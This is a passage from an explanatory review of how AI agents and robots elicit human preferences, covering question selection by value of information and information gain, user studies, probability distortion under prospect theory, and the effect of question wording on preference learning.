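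But people didn't find the method with questions significantly easier, even though many of them struggled with the keyboard. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several people complained about the wait. If an hour of their time is worth €20, each wait cost them 25 cents, and all 15 cost €3.75. That is far below the €6 per question assumed for the booking, so either that figure is too high or most of the cost is annoyance and mental effort, which a stopwatch doesn't measure. (The robot chose these questions by volume removal, which may have made them harder. One participant found it tricky to work out what they were asking.)

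Bıyık and colleagues also propose a stopping rule like the one based on net value, but with information gain in place of EVSI. They prove that looking further ahead wouldn't change the decision to stop, because if each answer depends only on the person's weights, two answers together never provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone. With EVSI, looking further ahead can change the decision, as Boutilier's ring of six outcomes showed. The drawback of using information gain is that the designer has to value a person's time in bits.

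### Studies from 2026

Merker and colleagues tested their robot arm in simulation and with 12 people, who taught it how to carry a mug of coffee. Each person answered ten questions, chosen by information gain, for each of two tasks under four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robot started with the ordinary belief or the corrected one, and whether it told the person which feature it was unsure about.

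Both changes significantly improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced people's reported workload. In simulation, however, adding explanations to the standard method made it worse. One possible reason is that a real person may answer more accurately with only one feature to think about, while a simulated person weighs four as accurately as one.

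Even so, participants didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. The researchers also gave participants their goals, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop. The study therefore shows how well people can apply a preference they are given, which is probably easier than working out their own.

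*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) improves the options a robot shows people. The robot draws several possible sets of weights from its belief, plans the best path for each, and asks about the pair of paths with the highest information gain. A weight that never affects the robot's plans can't produce two different paths, so the robot is less likely to ask about it. However, the robot also considers hypothetical changes to its surroundings, such as gravel in place of grass, so it may ask about preferences that don't matter for its current delivery. In a user study, people preferred *CRED* to earlier methods and reported a lower mental workload.

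*VISTA* (2026) applies a related measure to survey questions. It scores each question by how much the answer should reveal about the responses the system has to predict, and stops when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the first question's score. The number of questions can therefore vary between people, but the method doesn't weigh the benefit of a question against the effort of answering it.

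No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had people answer questions that an agent chose by EVSI, although the literature is large and one may exist. The volunteers who checked REVOIR, for example, only read finished conversations. The evidence that people can answer well-chosen questions therefore comes from studies of agents that chose them by information gain.

### When people misjudge probabilities

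An agent can allow for random mistakes if it knows how common they are. It is harder to allow for mistakes that always go in the same direction. In a well-known experiment, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If *u* is the utility of each sum and winning nothing has a utility of zero, the two choices imply:

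- *u*(3,000) > 0.8 *u*(4,000)
- *u*(3,000) < 0.8 *u*(4,000)

No utility function satisfies both. Cumulative prospect theory, a model by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, explains such choices by assuming that people replace each probability *p* with a distorted weight *w*(*p*). Hines and Larson (2010), in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, examine what this does to questions based on the standard gamble. Their users are simulated, but follow a version of the model fitted to human choices:

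*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.61 / (*p*^0.61 + (1 − *p*)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

This formula gives a 90% chance of the better outcome a weight of only 0.71. Suppose an outcome has a true utility of 0.71, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The person is then indifferent between getting this outcome for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. An agent that takes the answer literally infers a utility of 0.9.

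Suppose the agent must choose between a 95% chance of this outcome and an 85% chance of the best one, with the worst outcome as the alternative in both cases. It calculates expected utilities of 0.855 and 0.85 and picks the first option. The true figures are about 0.68 and 0.85, so the person loses about 0.17 in expected utility. The agent treats the utility as known exactly, so it asks no further questions. Repeating the question wouldn't help, because the person would give the same answer.

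Hines and Larson tested this pair of options with many different outcomes. Their agent asked questions until, by its own calculation, the maximum regret was at most 0.01. The true loss exceeded the guarantee in almost a third of cases, and by more than 0.1 in 12.5% of them.

The loss of 0.17 is calculated as if the distortion were a mistake. If the agent valued both options with the same distortion as the person, the loss would be about half as large. Hines (2011) argues in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* that the agent should use prospect theory to interpret answers but the true probabilities to choose, because expected utility describes how people should decide even if they don't. This seems reasonable when someone misjudges a 10% risk, but is less convincing when they understand the risk and still hate it.

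Hines and Larson replace the standard gamble with a question in which the distortion cancels out. The agent first finds a probability *p** whose weight is half the weight of 1 − *p**. For someone who doesn't distort probabilities, it is one third, while for the formula above it is about 24%. The agent then takes two outcomes *s* and *t* with known utilities, and asks the person to name an outcome *v* that makes these gambles equally attractive:

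- a *p** chance of *t*, otherwise *s*
- a 1 − *p** chance of *v*, otherwise *s*

The utility of *v* must then be halfway between those of *s* and *t*. In simulation, these questions worked for users with and without distorted probabilities, but finding *p** took about 14 extra questions. In the train booking, where knowing everything is worth €20.50, an agent could justify 14 questions only if each cost the traveller less than €1.50. Hines cites evidence that people distort probabilities more in medical decisions than in decisions about money, so the agent may not be able to reuse *p** for another kind of decision.

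The search for *p** also requires implausibly precise answers. It halves the range ten times, so the probabilities in the last two questions differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Hines and Larson acknowledge that people may not be able to compare gambles that accurately.

Besides the distortion, users' utilities may not have the shape an agent assumes. Hines compared several rules for choosing the next question. One rule, which predicted the answers by assuming a particular shape of utility function, needed 10.3 questions on average. A simpler rule that always halved the widest range needed 18.2. But when users' utilities were mostly random, the first rule failed to reach a decision for any user, even after 100 questions.

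Hines's *Simplified Preference Elicitation* later proposed asking people only whether they would accept a gamble with a given chance of winning one sum and otherwise losing another. This question should be easier to answer than a standard gamble, but the poster lists experiments with people as future work.

### What choices under uncertainty reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for an agent to keep asking questions that involve risk, despite these problems. Suppose a traveller can save an hour by booking a tight connection. Everyone would book a connection that is certain to work and nobody would book one that is certain to fail, so neither choice reveals how much the traveller minds being stranded. But a traveller who accepts a 10% risk of missing the connection and refuses a 20% risk must consider being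 stranded between four and nine times as bad as saving the hour is good.

Laidlaw and Russell study an observer who watches someone make many yes/no decisions of this kind. The person says yes whenever the probability that "yes" is correct reaches a threshold, which depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. To estimate the threshold to within *ε*, with a probability of failure of at most *δ*, it is enough to observe this many decisions:

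ln(2/*δ*) / (*dε*)

where *d* measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *d* is 1, and the observer needs 74 decisions to estimate the threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If every case is clear-cut, *d* is zero and no number of decisions is enough. An agent that could choose the cases would need only four, because each answer would halve the range, provided that every answer was correct.

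Laidlaw and Russell compare uncertain decisions with ones where the right answer is obvious, not with trade-offs between known outcomes. Their result therefore doesn't mean that gambles are always more informative than choices with known outcomes. For example, someone who pays £40 to save two hours reveals something about how much they value time without facing any risk.

They also assume that the observer knows how the probabilities are distributed and that the person minimises expected loss. They relax the second assumption for people who ignore some of the evidence, such as a doctor who looks only at heart rate and blood pressure, but leave prospect theory to future work. The distortion can matter a lot. By Hines and Larson's formula, a traveller who accepts at most a 10% risk of being stranded considers that outcome only about 2.5 times as bad as saving the hour is good, but the observer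 would conclude that the traveller considers it nine times as bad.

This theory is also in tension with the experiments on people. In the theory, the cases nearest a person's threshold reveal the most, but they are the hardest to answer because both options seem about equally good. The best question is one that different people would answer differently but each would find easy. If the agent thinks a traveller's limit is either 5% or 40%, it can ask about a risk of 20%. As it narrows the range, its questions become harder and the answers less reliable, so it can't keep halving the range forever.

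### Preferences that depend on the question

The studies with people did little to test whether preferences are stable. Bıyık and colleagues asked participants to rank the features of the task before the comparisons began, to encourage consistent answers. Merker's participants received their goals in advance. An assistant's user might not have thought about their preferences before being asked.

People may also want something different from what their behaviour suggests. Bıyık and colleagues cite research from 2017 in which people seemed to prefer a self-driving car that drove more timidly than they did. An agent that learned only from watching them drive would get this preference wrong, even if it measured their habits accurately.

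The wording of a question might matter too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that varied only the question people answered about pairs of paths. One version asked which path reflected better decision-making, and another asked which had better immediate outcomes. The same person could reasonably answer these differently. If one path picks up a coin and then heads for a dead end, while the other picks up nothing but heads for the exit, the first has the better immediate outcome and the second reflects the better decision. An agent that treats answers to one question as answers to the other will learn the wrong weights, even if people answer honestly.

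Researchers can estimate how often people make random mistakes by asking the same question twice. If each answer to a yes/no question is correct 90% of the time, independently of the other, the two will agree 82% of the time. But people who distort probabilities or misread the question the same way both times will give the same answer twice, so the test will make their answers look perfectly accurate.
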